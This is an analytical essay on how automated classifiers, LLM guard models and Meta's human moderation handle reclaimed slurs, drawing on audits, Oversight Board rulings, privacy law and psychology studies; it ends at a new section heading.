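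European Union law already restricts this kind of inference. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data about someone's sexual orientation or ethnic origin, among other sensitive subjects, unless an exception applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the protection extends to information that reveals a person's sexual orientation indirectly, such as the name of their partner. A platform that inferred a user was gay from his emojis and writing style would probably be processing sensitive data.

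Two of the exceptions could matter here, one for explicit consent and one for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A public biography that says "gay man" seems to fit the second, but a guess based on someone's writing style doesn't. But even an open statement doesn't justify every use. In 2024 the court ruled that a man who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event had not thereby allowed Facebook's owner to use other data about it for personalised advertising. Moderation has a different purpose, and a platform might argue that it is protecting the user, but it would still need a legal basis for the inference.

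Inferring identity could also out people. A platform that copied the AIWizards method would have a list of users whom a model had classified as LGBTQ+, and that list could leak or a hostile government could demand it. Dozens of countries still criminalize gay sex. Moderation decisions could also out people. If users knew that the platform deleted a certain joke when straight people posted it, they could guess that anyone whose joke stayed up had been classified as LGBTQ+.

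Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the problems of privacy, consent and stereotyping. They published only overall results, and they describe DeepSeek's labels as signs of "in-group affiliation or solidarity" rather than facts about anyone's identity. On their project page, they add that they don't endorse using the system to identify or expose LGBTQ+ people. That is a reasonable limit for a research project, but the prompt asked DeepSeek directly whether each user belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. Even if the answer is called a sign, it can still harm the user if it is wrong and reveal private information if it is correct.

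Visconti and Manzi considered the same approach but decided against it because they thought community membership labels would be subjective and hard to determine automatically, and that guessing without true labels could introduce more bias. Even a classifier that sorted people perfectly into "LGBTQ+" and "not LGBTQ+" would miss the narrower limits that some members place on who may use a particular slur.

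People can also claim to belong to a group when they don't. Damo and Ocampo quote a Spanish tweet that attacks an official account's support for Pride, uses a word derived from a slur to compare it to a circus, and ends with "PS: I'm gay". The author may well be an in-group member using a slur with contempt, or he may have added the last line to protect himself from criticism. The annotators labelled the post "not reclaimed", which seems right either way.

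False claims would become more common if they protected posts from deletion. Suppose enough hostile users added a rainbow flag that it appeared with 30% of the posts that aren't reclaimed, up from 10%. In the example above, the probability that a post with the flag is reclaimed would fall from 37% to about 17%. Honest users would lose out, because their flags would then be only weak evidence of reclaimed use.

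Instead of guessing, a platform could let users state privately that they belong to a group. It would consult this statement only when it was about to delete a post for a slur against that group. The statement could only help keep a post up, so people who said nothing would be treated exactly as a text-only classifier treats them now. Explicit consent is also one of the exceptions in Article 9, if users give it freely.

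Voluntary disclosure wouldn't solve everything. People who aren't out would face some pressure to disclose, because they would otherwise lose posts, and the platform would still hold a sensitive list. Bigots could lie in the private setting as easily as in a biography, though a platform could stop trusting the statement of anyone who kept posting obvious insults. Most importantly, the setting could only establish that an author belongs to the group, and members can use a slur with contempt too.

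Another option is to ask authors what they meant, without asking who they are. If a platform removed the gay man's post, he could appeal and explain that he was joking with friends at a gay bar. He would still reveal something about himself, but only when he had a reason to, and he would choose how much. A human moderator could then read his explanation alongside his friends' replies, which might show how they took the joke.

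## Moderation models given a written policy

If the gay man appealed, a human moderator would judge his post by the platform's written rules. Most classifiers never receive those rules. OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples, and that developers must retrain it if the policy changes. If a model instead reads the policy in its prompt, a platform could in principle exempt reclaimed slurs by adding a sentence to the policy.

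Many operators now have to replace Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, and Jigsaw isn't offering to help users migrate. Moving to another scoring service may not help with reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) analysed five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that the services flagged too many reclaimed slurs.

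### Four policies on hate speech

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang examined four possible replacements. Three are guard models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. The fourth, omni-moderation, is OpenAI's free scoring service.

| System | Hate policy | Slurs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Demeaning or dehumanising people for a protected characteristic | No mention | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
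| ShieldGemma | Targeting, belittling or vilifying people for one | Includes racial slurs, but allows positive references to a group | Score from 0 to 1 |
| WildGuard | "Toxic Language / Hate Speech", with no definition | No mention | Three yes-or-no answers |
| Omni-moderation | Expressing, inciting or promoting hate based on one | No mention | Flags and scores for each category |

Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* gives the model's full definition of hate, which covers responses that "demean or dehumanize people" for characteristics such as race or sexual orientation. NVIDIA lists the same definition for its successor, Llama Guard 4. Under this policy, the gay man's post about the bar should pass because it demeans nobody, and the straight man's should fail, but Llama Guard cannot tell the posts apart because their text is identical.

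Google's definition, in *ShieldGemma* (2024), is harder to apply. It lists "racial slurs" as an example of hate speech but allows content that refers to a protected group "in a positive manner". A Black man who greets a friend with the n-word arguably fits both parts, and the definition doesn't specify which takes priority. The prompt Google used in training has a shorter rule against hate, which doesn't mention slurs.

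ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text violates the policy, and its score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

One step in ShieldGemma's training could make it worse at recognizing reclaimed slurs. Google created extra examples by swapping identities, such as one nationality for another, and keeping the original labels. This discourages the model from treating a group's name as a sign of hate. But if the swap turned "as a gay man" into "as a straight man" in a post with a slur, the unchanged label would teach the model that the speaker's identity doesn't matter. People checked the new examples and removed bad ones, so they may have caught cases like this.

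Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) designed *WildGuard* to moderate conversations with chatbots. It detects harmful user requests, harmful chatbot replies, and refusals. To reduce false positives, they trained it on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to smash a ball in tennis. They list ten types of these requests, including figures of speech and words with two meanings, but not reclaimed slurs.

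OpenAI has a separate category for harassment, which covers harassing language "towards any target". A friendly exchange of insults could fall under this category even if the service correctly classified it as not hateful.

### Eight systems and 300 posts

Chance and Chang ran these four systems, along with four general language models and Perspective, on the posts that Chance and colleagues had collected for IYKYK. The general models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small model that the paper calls WildChat. Their correct label was the majority answer to one question, whether the slur was reclaimed if the author was in-group. They merged pride and insular reclamation into "reclaimed" and counted every other post as "derogatory".

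None of the systems agreed well with these labels. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, nearly every system had a negative kappa, and the highest, from Llama 3.1, was only 0.04.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as a harmful request, and its accuracy was 37%. Out of 300 posts, about 177 (59%) were reclaimed and 123 were derogatory. WildGuard classified about 111 correctly, all of them derogatory. The only posts it didn't flag were therefore about a dozen that the annotators had labelled derogatory.

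Llama Guard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the f-word and n-word at high rates, almost always as hate. It put reclaimed and derogatory posts in much the same categories. Omni-moderation often gave reclaimed posts high scores for harassment or hate, while many b-word posts that annotators called derogatory scored close to zero for hate.

Special training for moderation made no consistent difference. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the general model it is built on, but Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were practically tied. Chance and Chang conclude that whether a post containing a reclaimed slur stays up may depend on which company's system the platform bought. That seems right, and users wouldn't know this was the reason.

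### What happened when the prompt explained reclamation

The researchers then tried "steering" the systems, meaning they changed the prompt to get better decisions. When they added a statement to ShieldGemma's hate policy that reclaimed language isn't a violation, the model's F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

This looks like a big improvement, but a program that never looked at the posts could match it. Suppose the program leaves a random share *r* of posts alone and flags the rest. Since 59% of all posts are reclaimed, about 59% of those it leaves alone will be too, so its precision is 0.59. Its recall is *r*. The F1 is then:

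F1 = 2 × 0.59 × *r* / (0.59 + *r*)

Leaving 36% of posts unflagged gives an F1 of 0.45, and leaving 70% unflagged gives 0.64. Leaving every post unflagged gives 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's F1 with or without the extra sentence.

Something like this seems to have happened with ShieldGemma. The new sentence lowered its score by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general drop that helped reclaimed posts mostly because there were more of them, and they warn that the system would now miss more real insults.

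That interpretation fits the n-word and the b-word better than the f-word. For the n-word, scores fell by almost the same amount for reclaimed posts (0.15) as for derogatory ones (0.13). For the b-word, they fell less for reclaimed posts (0.02) than for derogatory ones (0.05). There were 100 posts for each slur, and annotators called the n-word reclaimed most often and the b-word least often. Given the overall averages, f-word scores must have fallen by about 0.17 for reclaimed posts and 0.05 for derogatory ones. So the sentence probably helped ShieldGemma distinguish between uses of the f-word, but not of the other two slurs.

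The general models got a much longer prompt that defined "reclaimed", "derogatory" and eight contexts, such as quotation and sarcasm. F1 rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. Most of the labels that Gemma 2 changed became correct, but this could easily happen by chance. If a model that had labeled nearly every post derogatory switched posts to "reclaimed" at random, about 59% of the changed labels would be correct.

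Accuracy is a better guide here, because always answering "reclaimed" gets only 59%. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o and the system listed as omni-moderation beat that figure. No other system did with either prompt.

The improvement may have come from parts of the longer prompt other than the definitions. That prompt also told the model to act as an expert in sociolinguistics and to assume that the author belonged to the group that had reclaimed the word. The annotators had made the same assumption, but the shorter prompt left it out, so a model given that prompt was marked against answers to a different question. Dorn and colleagues had already found that stating the author's identity could by itself change a model's decisions. To separate the effects, someone would have to test the definitions and the assumption in separate prompts.

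The longer prompt clearly changed the models' written reasons. These began to include words from the prompt, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", and omitted some details they had included before, such as emojis and hashtags. Chance and Chang take this as a sign of more superficial reasoning. It might be, but a human moderator just given a set of definitions would probably start quoting them too. The researchers acknowledge that word counts can't establish how deeply a model reasoned.

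### Are the labels good enough?

Labeling all non-reclaimed posts "derogatory" makes some of the labels wrong. Few people would hear pride or camaraderie in the IYKYK post about smoking 20 cigarettes, so it would presumably be labeled derogatory, and a model that correctly classified it as harmless would be marked wrong. The same is true of many quotations and discussions of slurs. The annotators had answered a separate question about whether each use was derogatory, and those answers would have been better labels for this purpose.

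The annotators also agreed so little, especially about the n-word, that their majority vote is an unreliable standard. A Black annotator compared with the others would often have scored a kappa near zero too. This disagreement may partly explain the ranking of the three slurs, so kappa alone doesn't show that the models understand Black speakers least.

 

F1 gives better evidence of a problem with the n-word. Annotators labeled it reclaimed more often than the other two slurs, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would get its highest F1 on the n-word. The systems tested had their lowest F1 on it, so they must have labeled many n-word posts derogatory that most annotators considered reclaimed.

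The outputs of the guard models don't quite match the labels either. Llama Guard 3 can mark a post unsafe because it is sexual, and the audit counted that as classifying the slur as derogatory. WildGuard was used to classify whether tweets were harmful requests, although most tweets aren't requests. Its results don't show that it fails at its intended job, but it flagged about 96% of all the posts, so a platform shouldn't use it on ordinary posts, and relabelling wouldn't change that.

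Chance and Chang also conclude that only some systems can be steered, and that Llama Guard 3 isn't one of them. But Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* says developers can rewrite the category descriptions in the prompt. An operator could add a sentence about reclaimed slurs to the hate category, much as the researchers did with ShieldGemma. The audit didn't test this, so it's unknown whether the change would affect Llama Guard 3's classifications.

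### A scoring service that wrote reasons

The audit lists omni-moderation among the systems that explained their decisions in writing. But according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model returns only flags, scores and the type of input that triggered them, so it has no way to write an explanation.

The most likely explanation is that a chat model wrote the reasons. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores in the same call that asks a chat model for a reply, and it returns the scores alongside the model's usual reply. The audit refers to an "integrated configuration" of omni-moderation, which sounds like this option, though the audit doesn't describe the set-up.

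If so, the labels and F1 reported for omni-moderation came from a chat model, and only the hate and harassment scores came from the moderation service. This would explain why the longer prompt affected "omni-moderation" and GPT-4o so similarly. ShieldGemma would also be the only purpose-built system that the researchers managed to steer.

### Does a model follow a policy it wouldn't have chosen?

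A general model already has tendencies from its training, and an operator's policy may conflict with them. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, measured how often models follow the policy when it does. They first asked Llama 3.1 and another small model, Mistral 7B, to remove or allow each of 500 tweets, without giving the models any rules. The tweets came from the dataset that Davidson and colleagues published in 2017; 150 were labelled hate speech, 200 offensive and 150 neither.

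Without rules, Llama removed 373 of the tweets and Mistral removed 414. Under a permissive policy that allowed removal only for explicit dehumanisation based on a protected characteristic, Llama reversed 50.9% of its removals and Mistral reversed 73.4%. That left about 183 removals by Llama and 110 by Mistral.

The researchers overstate the models' resistance to the policy by counting all these remaining removals as resistance. Some of the 150 tweets labelled hate speech were presumably dehumanising, and the policy required the models to remove those. Mistral's 110 removals could in principle all have been correct, but Llama's could all have been correct only if at least 33 tweets that annotators hadn't labelled hate speech were also dehumanising.

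Further training on 1,500 examples labelled under the new policy did not reliably help. It raised the share of reversals to 60.6% for Llama but lowered it to 64.0% for Mistral. An operator who writes an exception for reclaimed slurs therefore can't assume that a small model will apply it, whether the exception is in the prompt or the training data.

### Models that also know who is posting

GPT-4o looks considerably better at judging reclaimed slurs in experiments that give it information about the post's author. *Policy Over Purpose* never varied the author, but *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* did. Its conjoint experiments varied several features of simulated posts at once to estimate how much each one affected the moderation decision. GPT-4o took the author's race into account, and its decisions followed human judgements about who may use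 reclaimed slurs.

A related study, *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, gave several models a hate speech policy and compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger, more advanced models came close to human judgement, but demographic biases remained.

These results are compatible with the audit. A conjoint experiment can show that, on average, a model is more lenient by about the right amount towards Black authors who use the n-word. The model could still misjudge many individual posts, including those in which a Black author uses the word with contempt.

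Small details of a policy can affect the decisions of models that reason before they answer. In an example from *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a model had to choose which of two posts a human should review first. It gave lower priority to the one with a slur for white people, on the grounds that the policy emphasised protecting historically marginalised groups. A platform that wanted every slur treated equally would have to say so in its policy.

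### Writing a policy for the bar post

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for operators who write their own policies. It comes in two sizes, and anyone can download it. The model takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision that the operator can check against the reasoning.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy of about 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), with instructions, definitions, criteria and short borderline examples. It also advises operators to avoid vague words such as "usually", state which rule takes priority when two conflict, and send unclear cases to a person. Following this advice would have fixed the conflict between racial slurs and positive references in ShieldGemma's definition.

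For the bar post, the policy could define reclaimed use and give the same sentence as two examples, one written by a gay man to his friends and one by a straight man complaining about the customers. The operator would also have to send the model whatever it knew about the author and the conversation. If the operator had no such information, the policy could require the model to pass the post to a human moderator instead of guessing.

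OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. This matters less for reclaimed slurs, because nobody has published nearly that many reliable examples. Gpt-oss-safeguard is also slow and expensive to run on every post. OpenAI's solution is to have a small, fast classifier pick out the posts that need attention and the reasoning model review those. A text-only classifier would suit the first step well, because it is quite good at finding posts that contain a slur.

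OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on its own policies, a 2022 moderation dataset and questions users had asked a chatbot, but none of the published results concerns reclaimed slurs. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 all date from 2024, so the audit provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Its omni-moderation results are less dated, because OpenAI still offers the 2024 version and now documents how to use it with GPT-6.2 Astra.

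Newer general models also made mistakes on reclaimed slurs in MultiPRIDE and *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, but neither test gave those models both information about the author and a policy with an explicit exception. A better test would present each post twice under the same policy, changing only the author, and would include posts in which group members use the slur with contempt.

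## Meta's exception for self-referential slurs

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has had a written exception for reclaimed slurs for years. People who think Meta wrongly removed their post can appeal to the company, and then to the Oversight Board, an outside body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Four of the Board's rulings since 2022 cover eight posts that contained slurs and that Meta removed even though its rules allowed the posts.

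### What the rule allows

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear. If the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the post. A separate exception covers people who repeat a slur to condemn or report on it.

The ban covers describing people with a slur as well as attacking them, so the gay man's post about the bar is allowed only if the exception applies. His use is arguably self-referential because he belongs to the crowd he is describing, but nothing in the post shows that he belongs to it. Meta could therefore remove both his post and the straight man's without breaking its rule.

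A man who calls himself the f-word in disgust fits the exception's term "self-referential", although Kurrek and colleagues would class his use as derogatory. The term "empowering" leaves out a lot of friendly talk. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)*, which surveyed gay people, distinguishes three motives for reclaiming slurs. Regaining control sounds like empowerment, but humour and closeness to others in the community sound much less like it.

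In January 2025, Meta rewrote and renamed its "Hate Speech" policy. It dropped several specific bans, such as the one on comparing women to household objects, and now allows people to call others mentally ill for being gay. The digital rights group EFF objected that Meta was loosening its rules selectively and allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech in particular. Meta kept its ban on slurs, and a gay man can still lose an Instagram post for calling himself the f-word.

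Meta also kept the exception but softened its wording slightly. It used to require people "to clearly indicate their intent", and now it requires only that the intention be clear. This may not change much, because the Board had already decided in 2021 that context could show a user's intent without an explicit statement.

### From a slur list to a moderator

Meta keeps a separate list of slurs for each "market", a combination of countries and languages. According to Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists*, last updated in August 2022, staff collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a word before they list it. They audit the lists once a year. Software highlights listed words for human reviewers, including words from other markets' lists. Meta assigns posts to reviewers mainly by language and partly by region.

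If context is lacking and reviewers see no permitted use, they "err towards considering the content violating", so they would remove the bar post. This default makes the fewest mistakes only if most unclear posts are derogatory, which Meta hasn't shown.

Meta can learn of a post through software or a user report. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that it would look proactively for illegal and high-severity violations and rely more on user reports for the rest. It later told the Board that this shift included hateful conduct. Software should then wrongly catch fewer reclaimed slurs, but people who dislike a group can still report its members' posts.

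### Five moderators and one post

That may have happened to an Instagram account about queer narratives in Arabic culture. In November 2021 it posted a series of pictures, each showing an insult for effeminate men. The caption explained, in Arabic and English, that the author didn't condone using these words as insults and wanted to reclaim their power. The author told the Board that homophobic trolls often mass-reported the account's posts.

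According to the Oversight Board's 2022 decision *Reclaiming Arabic words*, two users reported the post within three hours, one for nudity or sexual activity and the other for sexual solicitation. One moderator took no action, but a second removed the post as hate speech. Its author appealed, and a third moderator restored it. Another user then reported it as hate speech, a fourth moderator removed it again, and a fifth rejected the author's second appeal.

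All five moderators were fluent in Arabic, but three misapplied the rule to a post that stated its purpose in the caption. The IYKYK annotators disagreed partly because they had no context and could each apply their own standard, whereas Meta's moderators had a shared rule and the poster's explanation. Meta couldn't say what had gone wrong because it didn't ask moderators to record their reasons.

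Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to flag it for an internal team. The Board pointed out that posts in English and accounts with many American followers are more likely to be noticed this way. After the Board took the case, Meta audited one of the words and removed it from its Arabic list, but kept it on the list for the Maghreb, in north-west Africa.

### A performer and a carousel

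In May 2024 a drag performer posted a video of a show on Instagram and, in the caption, used an adjective made from the f-slur to describe themself as a kind of martyr. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* reports that Meta removed the post and restored it only after the Board asked about it. The performer, who is queer and trans, told the Board that the post helped them get bookings, so the mistaken removal threatened their income. Jigsaw's Perspective had also scored drag queens' accounts as unusually toxic. The Board ruled on April 23, 2025, eleven months after the post, according to Meta's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025).

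Meta also mistakenly removed an image that contained no slur. It was one of nine that a Brazilian user posted in September 2025 to honour older lesbian couples whose families and neighbours had called them close friends. Two of the other images contained "sapatão", a Brazilian slur for lesbians. The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram* quotes one of these, which called every "sapatão" powerful.

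The Oversight Board overturned the removal in the spring of 2026. *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* cites an earlier case in which moderators misunderstood a carousel because their review system didn't display all of it. In these cases, the missing context was elsewhere in the same post, not in the author's identity.

### Five posts in June 2026

On June 16, 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on five more posts, published between April and November 2025. Its *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) gives Meta's reason for restoring each one.

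| Country | How the post used a slur | Why Meta restored it |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | A drag queen on a podcast describes their own walk and clothes with a Greek equivalent of the f-word | Self-referential |
| Germany | A Turkish speaker in Berlin calls themself a Turkish equivalent of the f-word | Self-referential |
| Ecuador | A commenter calls a friend "my cholo", a word for Indigenous and mestizo people of lower social class | Often endearing in Ecuador |
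| United States | A white rapper replaces the n-word in a Black rapper's lyrics with a slur for white people | Self-referential |
| India | A video tells the story of the revolutionary Udaiya Chamar | Raises awareness of Dalit history |

"Chamar" is a casteist slur that many Dalits, members of India's most oppressed castes, have reclaimed. It is also part of the name of the man in the video, so telling his full story requires using it. A classifier trained to react to the word would flag his name every time. In the Ecuadorian case, Meta relied on the local norm, as it should under Bolinger's theory.

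The Board doesn't say whether software or a person removed any of the five posts, so the removals may not be classifier errors. They also largely predate Meta's newest systems. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026) describes the company as just beginning to deploy more advanced AI for enforcement.

### The Turkish speaker in Berlin

The Berlin video should have been one of the easier posts to judge. Its author walks down a street and says in Turkish that they are probably shocking the city's Turks "as a Turkish-speaking" f-word, which is why they want to speak a lot of Turkish while filming. The caption calls Berlin fabulous and says the author's visibility surely shocked people from Turkey.

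Here the author applies the slur to themself and plainly enjoys being seen. Bianchi would probably call this use echoic, since the author borrows the word a shocked passer-by might use and mocks the shock. Hom would want to rule out self-hatred, which the caption more or less does. A moderator could see all this without opening the author's profile.

The difficulty was probably practical, because a reviewer or program had to understand spoken Turkish in a video filmed in Germany and connect it with a caption that contained no slur. A system that only detected a listed slur would have missed everything that made the post friendly. Under the routing Meta described in 2022, the post should have gone to Turkish-speaking reviewers, but the Board doesn't say whether it did.

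In the appeal, the author wrote that the video was "made by a person that is part of the marginalized group" and contained a reclaimed word. That made the person's identity explicit, but it was already fairly obvious from the video.

### The rap battle

The American video opens with a clip from an earlier battle in which a Black rapper repeatedly uses the n-word. His white opponent then performs the same sequence but replaces the n-word with a slur for white people. Each man uses a slur for his own race, so a simple in-group test would allow both.

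But it isn't clear that the white rapper is reclaiming anything. On Ritchie's account, a reclaimed slur gets its positive force from resistance to oppression, and white Americans don't have a comparable history of oppression to resist. His line makes sense as a parody of his opponent's. The parody could be affectionate, or it could suggest that the two words are equivalent and the fuss about one of them is silly. Knowing his race doesn't help much in deciding between these readings.

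Meta pointed to first-person language, such as "one of my" followed by the slur, but this is weak evidence by itself. If the white rapper had repeated the n-word instead of replacing it, he would still have said "one of my", but hardly anyone would have called the line self-referential. The first-person wording helps only if the moderator also knows the speaker's race. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) mentions the race of both men when it calls the white rapper's use "comparable" to the Black rapper's. A moderator can guess someone's race from a video, but this raises much the same privacy objections as guessing it from a profile.

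The person who posted the video may not have spoken the slurs. The Board doesn't identify this user as either rapper, and a fan who shares a battle isn't using the slurs self-referentially. In the Greek video, a podcast guest spoke the slur, and someone else may have posted the clip. A classifier that looked up the account's biography, as the MultiPRIDE systems did, could be checking someone who didn't say the slur.

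The user called the battle "a friendly, artistic exchange" in which exaggerated language is part of the art form. That seems a better reason to restore the video than the one Meta gave. Rappers in a battle perform insults for an audience that knows the conventions, and neither man was using a slur against the other's race. Meta's decision was sensible, but a model trained on its stated reason might learn to allow any slur that follows "my".

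### Appeals and audits

All five users explained their posts when they appealed. The Greek user wrote about "slurs that people use against us", and the Ecuadorian user described a greeting to a friend. But the posts already contained most of the evidence, so the appeals may have helped mainly by getting someone to look again.

The Board has spent years asking Meta to improve this process. This is how its main recommendations stood in its 2025 and 2026 rulings:

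| Recommendation | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let users say in an appeal that an exception applies | "Two Buttons" Meme, 2021 | Partly done |
| Prioritise those appeals for human review | "Two Buttons" Meme, 2021 | Meta is assessing feasibility |
| Test accuracy on the exceptions, including self-referential use | Wampum Belt, 2021 | Done, according to the Board |
| Publish accuracy audits that people can compare across languages or regions | Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality, 2024 | In progress, no data shared |

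On the first, Meta now lets users add context to an appeal, but it hasn't told the Board which markets and languages have this option. On the third, Meta gave the Board precision figures for its hate speech policy.

In response to the recommendation on audits, Meta first agreed to share global accuracy data with the Board confidentially. It then postponed the assessment until its teams had adjusted to relying more on user reports. Later it reported that it had launched the first version of a new measurement system and would share results as the system matured. In May 2026, 73 of the Board's recommendations on all subjects were still in progress, some since 2023.

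Meta has done more on its slur lists. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* reports that Meta audited its lists in 22 countries that held elections that year. An audit can remove a word that is no longer offensive, but it doesn't show how often moderators misjudge the words that remain.

### How often does Meta get it wrong?

The rulings can't be used to estimate how often Meta makes mistakes. Seven of the eight posts come from summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta has already admitted a mistake, so that sample contains only errors. The rulings also don't prove that Meta does worse in languages other than English. Only one of the June posts was in English, but most people in the world don't post in English.

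The sample also favours easy cases, because Meta reverses itself when a second look makes the author's intention clear. If the gay man appealed over the bar post, Meta could reply that his intention was unclear and the removal was correct, and the case would never become a summary decision. The sample omits people whose posts Meta wrongly left up, so the rulings don't show how many bigots benefit from the exception.

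Meta's own figures are too broad to show how well it applies the exception. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts global precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake. In March, Meta instead reported that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. That rate is much lower because it is a share of all posts, including those nobody would have considered removing. It still allows for up to 100 million mistakes per 100 billion posts.

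Readers can learn little about slurs from either figure. Suppose Meta removes a million posts at 91% precision, so that 90,000 removals are wrong, and 1,000 of the wrongly removed posts contained reclaimed slurs. Leaving those 1,000 posts up would raise precision only to 91.1%. (The numbers of posts are invented.) Precision also leaves out the posts with reclaimed slurs that Meta correctly left up. To measure how well the exception works, Meta would have to sample posts with reclaimed slurs, including those still up, and publish the share it removed in each language.

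Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the end of 2024 and the start of 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the figure. The digital rights organisation SMEX argues that the fall partly reflects Meta looking for fewer violations. That is very likely true, but the fall is still an improvement for someone whose reclaimed slur stays up.

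### Do reclaimed slurs help or harm the people who hear them?

The exception could be a bad policy even if Meta enforced it perfectly. The main psychological argument for it comes from the self-labelling experiments in *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013). People felt more powerful after using a slur for themselves, and they were more willing to do so if they thought of their group as powerful. Feeling powerful as individuals didn't make them more willing.

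Galinsky's team studied people who labelled themselves, but much reclaimed use is between friends. Mauro Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2023), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, asked 158 gay men, recruited in Portugal and through a British research site, to recall an occasion when someone had used a homophobic slur for them. Depending on the group, the speaker was the man himself, another gay man or a straight man. (Mauro Bianchi is a psychologist, not the philosopher who proposed the echo theory.)

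| Who used the slur | How negative it felt | How powerful he felt |
|---|---|---|
| The man himself | 4.33 | 5.19 |
| Another gay man | 3.93 | 4.24 |
| A straight man | 6.25 | 2.92 |

Both scales run from 1 to 7. A slur from another gay man felt about as mild as one the participant had used for himself, and far milder than one from a straight man. But the men were recalling different occasions, perhaps a joke at dinner or a threat in the street, so the speaker's sexuality wasn't the only difference. The study also had no group recalling the plain word "gay", so it can't show that a reclaimed slur is better for anyone than no slur.

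Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026), in *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*, studied people who overhear reclaimed slurs. Petrova (2026), in *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*, describes their method. The researchers told 489 heterosexual Poles that they were testing software for cleaning up recordings made in crowds. Some heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard an anti-gay slur and were told it was recorded at either a pride parade or an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated the offensiveness of new, openly hateful recordings.

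Conservatives and moderates who had heard the slur at a "pride parade" found the hateful recordings less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. This desensitisation was linked to lower acceptance of gay people, for instance as neighbours. Liberals showed no significant effect. A second experiment, with 242 conservatives, again found desensitisation. These results are consistent with *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018), which linked frequent exposure to ordinary hate speech with greater prejudice.

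The third experiment's results are harder for defenders of reclamation to explain. Among 181 gay Poles, hearing a recording of the slur used at a pride parade lowered people's mood about as much as hearing it used as ordinary hate speech, and it didn't protect them from the insults that followed. Facial-expression software measured similar levels of negative emotion in both cases. Neither kind of recording reduced participants' sense of power or increased their internalised homophobia.

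These results are compatible with the earlier ones because the two lines of research mostly measured different people. Calling himself the f-word can make a gay man feel stronger while making a gay stranger who overhears it feel worse. The Polish experiments also marked a use as "reclaimed" mainly by telling listeners where it had been recorded. A short clip of a stranger at a parade leaves out the friendship and shared history that, according to most of the theories, make a reclaimed use friendly. Hostility to LGBT people is common in Polish public life, so the effects might be weaker elsewhere.

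### Is the exception worth having?

Puchała and colleagues conclude that the harms of reclaimed homophobic language may outweigh its benefits. Their experiments measured harm to listeners but not benefits to speakers, so they can't establish which is greater. They also don't show that banning reclaimed slurs would help. In Kurrek and colleagues' Reddit comments, derogatory uses outnumbered reclaimed ones by 37 to 1. If Facebook is at all similar, people who become used to slurs there do so mostly through derogatory uses.

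Without the exception, Meta would have been correct under its own rules to remove both the drag performer's post and the Berlin video, and nobody could have appealed on the grounds that the author was celebrating. Even if moderators often misapply the exception, it gives users a ground for appeal that Meta has to accept when someone reviews the post properly. The exception seems worth keeping, unless an audit finds that it protects a large number of derogatory posts.

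The experiments do give Meta a reason to consider who sees a reclaimed slur. It could leave such a post up for the author's followers but stop recommending it to strangers, who are more likely to misunderstand it or be hurt by it. This would suit the gay man in the bar, who was writing only to his friends, but would be much worse for the drag performer, who needed strangers to see the post and book a show.

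## Chat assistants asked to use or discuss a slur

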